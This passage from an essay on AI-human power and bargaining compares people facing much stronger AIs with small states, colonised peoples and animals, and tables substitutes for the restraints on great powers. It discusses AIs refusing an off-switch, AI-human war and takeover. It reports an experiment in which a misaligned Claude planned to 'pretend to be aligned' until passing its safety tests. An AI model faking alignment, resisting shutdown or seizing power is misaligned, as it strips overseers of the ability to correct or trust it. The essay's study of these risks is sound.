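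Some bargains between people and AIs would shift power away from the side that made the concession, leaving it less able to resist the next demand. This would happen to AIs if they agreed to a reliable off-switch, and to people if they agreed to let AIs improve themselves.

A war between people and AIs might be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare civilians, cities and prisoners because each side has its own to lose. They can agree on limits without negotiating when there is an obvious place to stop, such as a border or a ban on poison gas. AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory, so people would have nothing similar to spare in return. Data centres may also be inside human cities, making them hard to attack without killing people.

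Goldstein suggests separating military AIs from civilian ones, giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, letting them take part in democratic politics, and limiting how fast their capabilities grow. Separate territory could help when each side can hurt the other, but it does not stop a side that has nothing to fear from invading. Limiting capability growth is the most important of these measures because it could keep AIs from becoming so strong that deals no longer matter.

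### States, colonised peoples or animals?

Hopeful writers tend to compare people living alongside strong AI to small traders or retirees, while pessimists tend to compare them to animals. Assadi notes that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, although the company is far more sophisticated than he is. A great power and a small state make a better comparison, because Amazon is subject to police and courts stronger than it is, whereas no court can compel a great power.

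| | Small states and great powers | Colonised peoples and empires | Animals and people | People and much stronger AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the two sides make agreements?** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Does the stronger side need the weaker?** | Sometimes | Often for labour, less often where settlers wanted land | Some species, for food or work | Perhaps for a time |
| **Do other strong parties protect the weaker?** | Often | Seldom | Only where some people care | Only if other AIs or their designers arrange it |
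| **Do both have the same basic needs?** | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| **Did the weaker side design the stronger?** | No | No | No | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human law protects animals only as far as human values and tastes require. Assadi replies, following the researcher Katja Grace, that the main reason people do not trade with ants is that they cannot talk to them. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes, if people could hire them. People and AIs can talk, so the comparison with animals is too bleak in that respect. But being able to talk makes a bargain possible without ensuring one. Farm animals are very useful to people and still fare badly, because people can take what they want from them without a bargain.

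The comparison with small states works best while AIs are divided, need people and could suffer badly in a war. The closest comparison for AIs far stronger than everyone else is with colonised peoples, who could trade and make treaties but often could not enforce the terms. Their fates varied widely. Assadi notes that under British rule some Indian royal houses kept lands until 1948, while in Tasmania colonists killed many of the inhabitants and removed most of the survivors. He infers that people would be in most danger if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly confronted them, and safer if many kinds of AI developed gradually inside human institutions.

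Even colonised peoples had some advantages that people might lack when facing AI. Their rulers were human, sometimes faced protests at home and could eventually tire of the expense. But the designers of AI have some chance to choose what it will care about, which no colonised people did with its conquerors.

### From power to alignment

AI systems may lack several things that have restrained great powers, and designers could try to supply substitutes:

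| What restrains a great power | Why AIs may lack it | What designers could try instead |
|---|---|---|
| **Human needs.** Its leaders and soldiers need food, safety and other people | Machines could live without clean air or farmland | Concern for people's welfare for its own sake |
| **Fear of retaliation.** Its cities and armies are exposed | Copies may survive in many places | Willingness to accept correction and shutdown, even when able to resist |
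| **Domestic critics.** Voters, soldiers and officials may object | Copies of one system may all agree | Systems that refuse to harm people and report others that do |
| **Peers who object.** Other states may punish it | Other AIs may care only about harm to AIs | Several independently built systems that treat harm to people as a breach |

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to have. If it worked, AIs might protect people even when they could safely rob them, as parents protect infants. Alignment might also benefit people more than trade would. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, compares what you gain from trading with the world economy to what you would gain if that economy's greatest wish were to please you.

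Hanson's preference for law still leaves the problem of values. A robot may obey the law out of self-interest, whatever else it wants, as long as people can punish it. Once people cannot punish it and other robots do not, it will obey only if it values doing so. A commenter on Hanson's post asked why anyone who could build that value into robots would not also give them other good values. Salib and Goldstein cite a proposal to train AIs to want to follow the law and would add outside penalties, a combination that makes sense while the penalties still work.

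Assadi hopes that property rights would also encourage alignment, because a company would recover its training costs only if its AIs chose to hand over their wages. Filan replied that if developers could make AIs that generous, they could probably make them safe without property rights. Assadi agreed, provided the generosity was guaranteed to last. But he expects AIs' values to drift as they design and replace one another, and wants property rights to protect people when that happens. The rights would then have to work when AIs were strongest and cared least about people.

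An AI's values are also hard to learn while it is still weak, because a system that fears deletion has reason to behave well whatever it wants. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic built a deliberately misaligned version of its model Claude. The model reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its safety tests. Good behaviour under supervision is therefore limited evidence of how a system would act with nothing to fear. Developers would learn more by studying how the system reaches its decisions, and by testing whether it still leaves people alone when it believes it could harm them without being punished.
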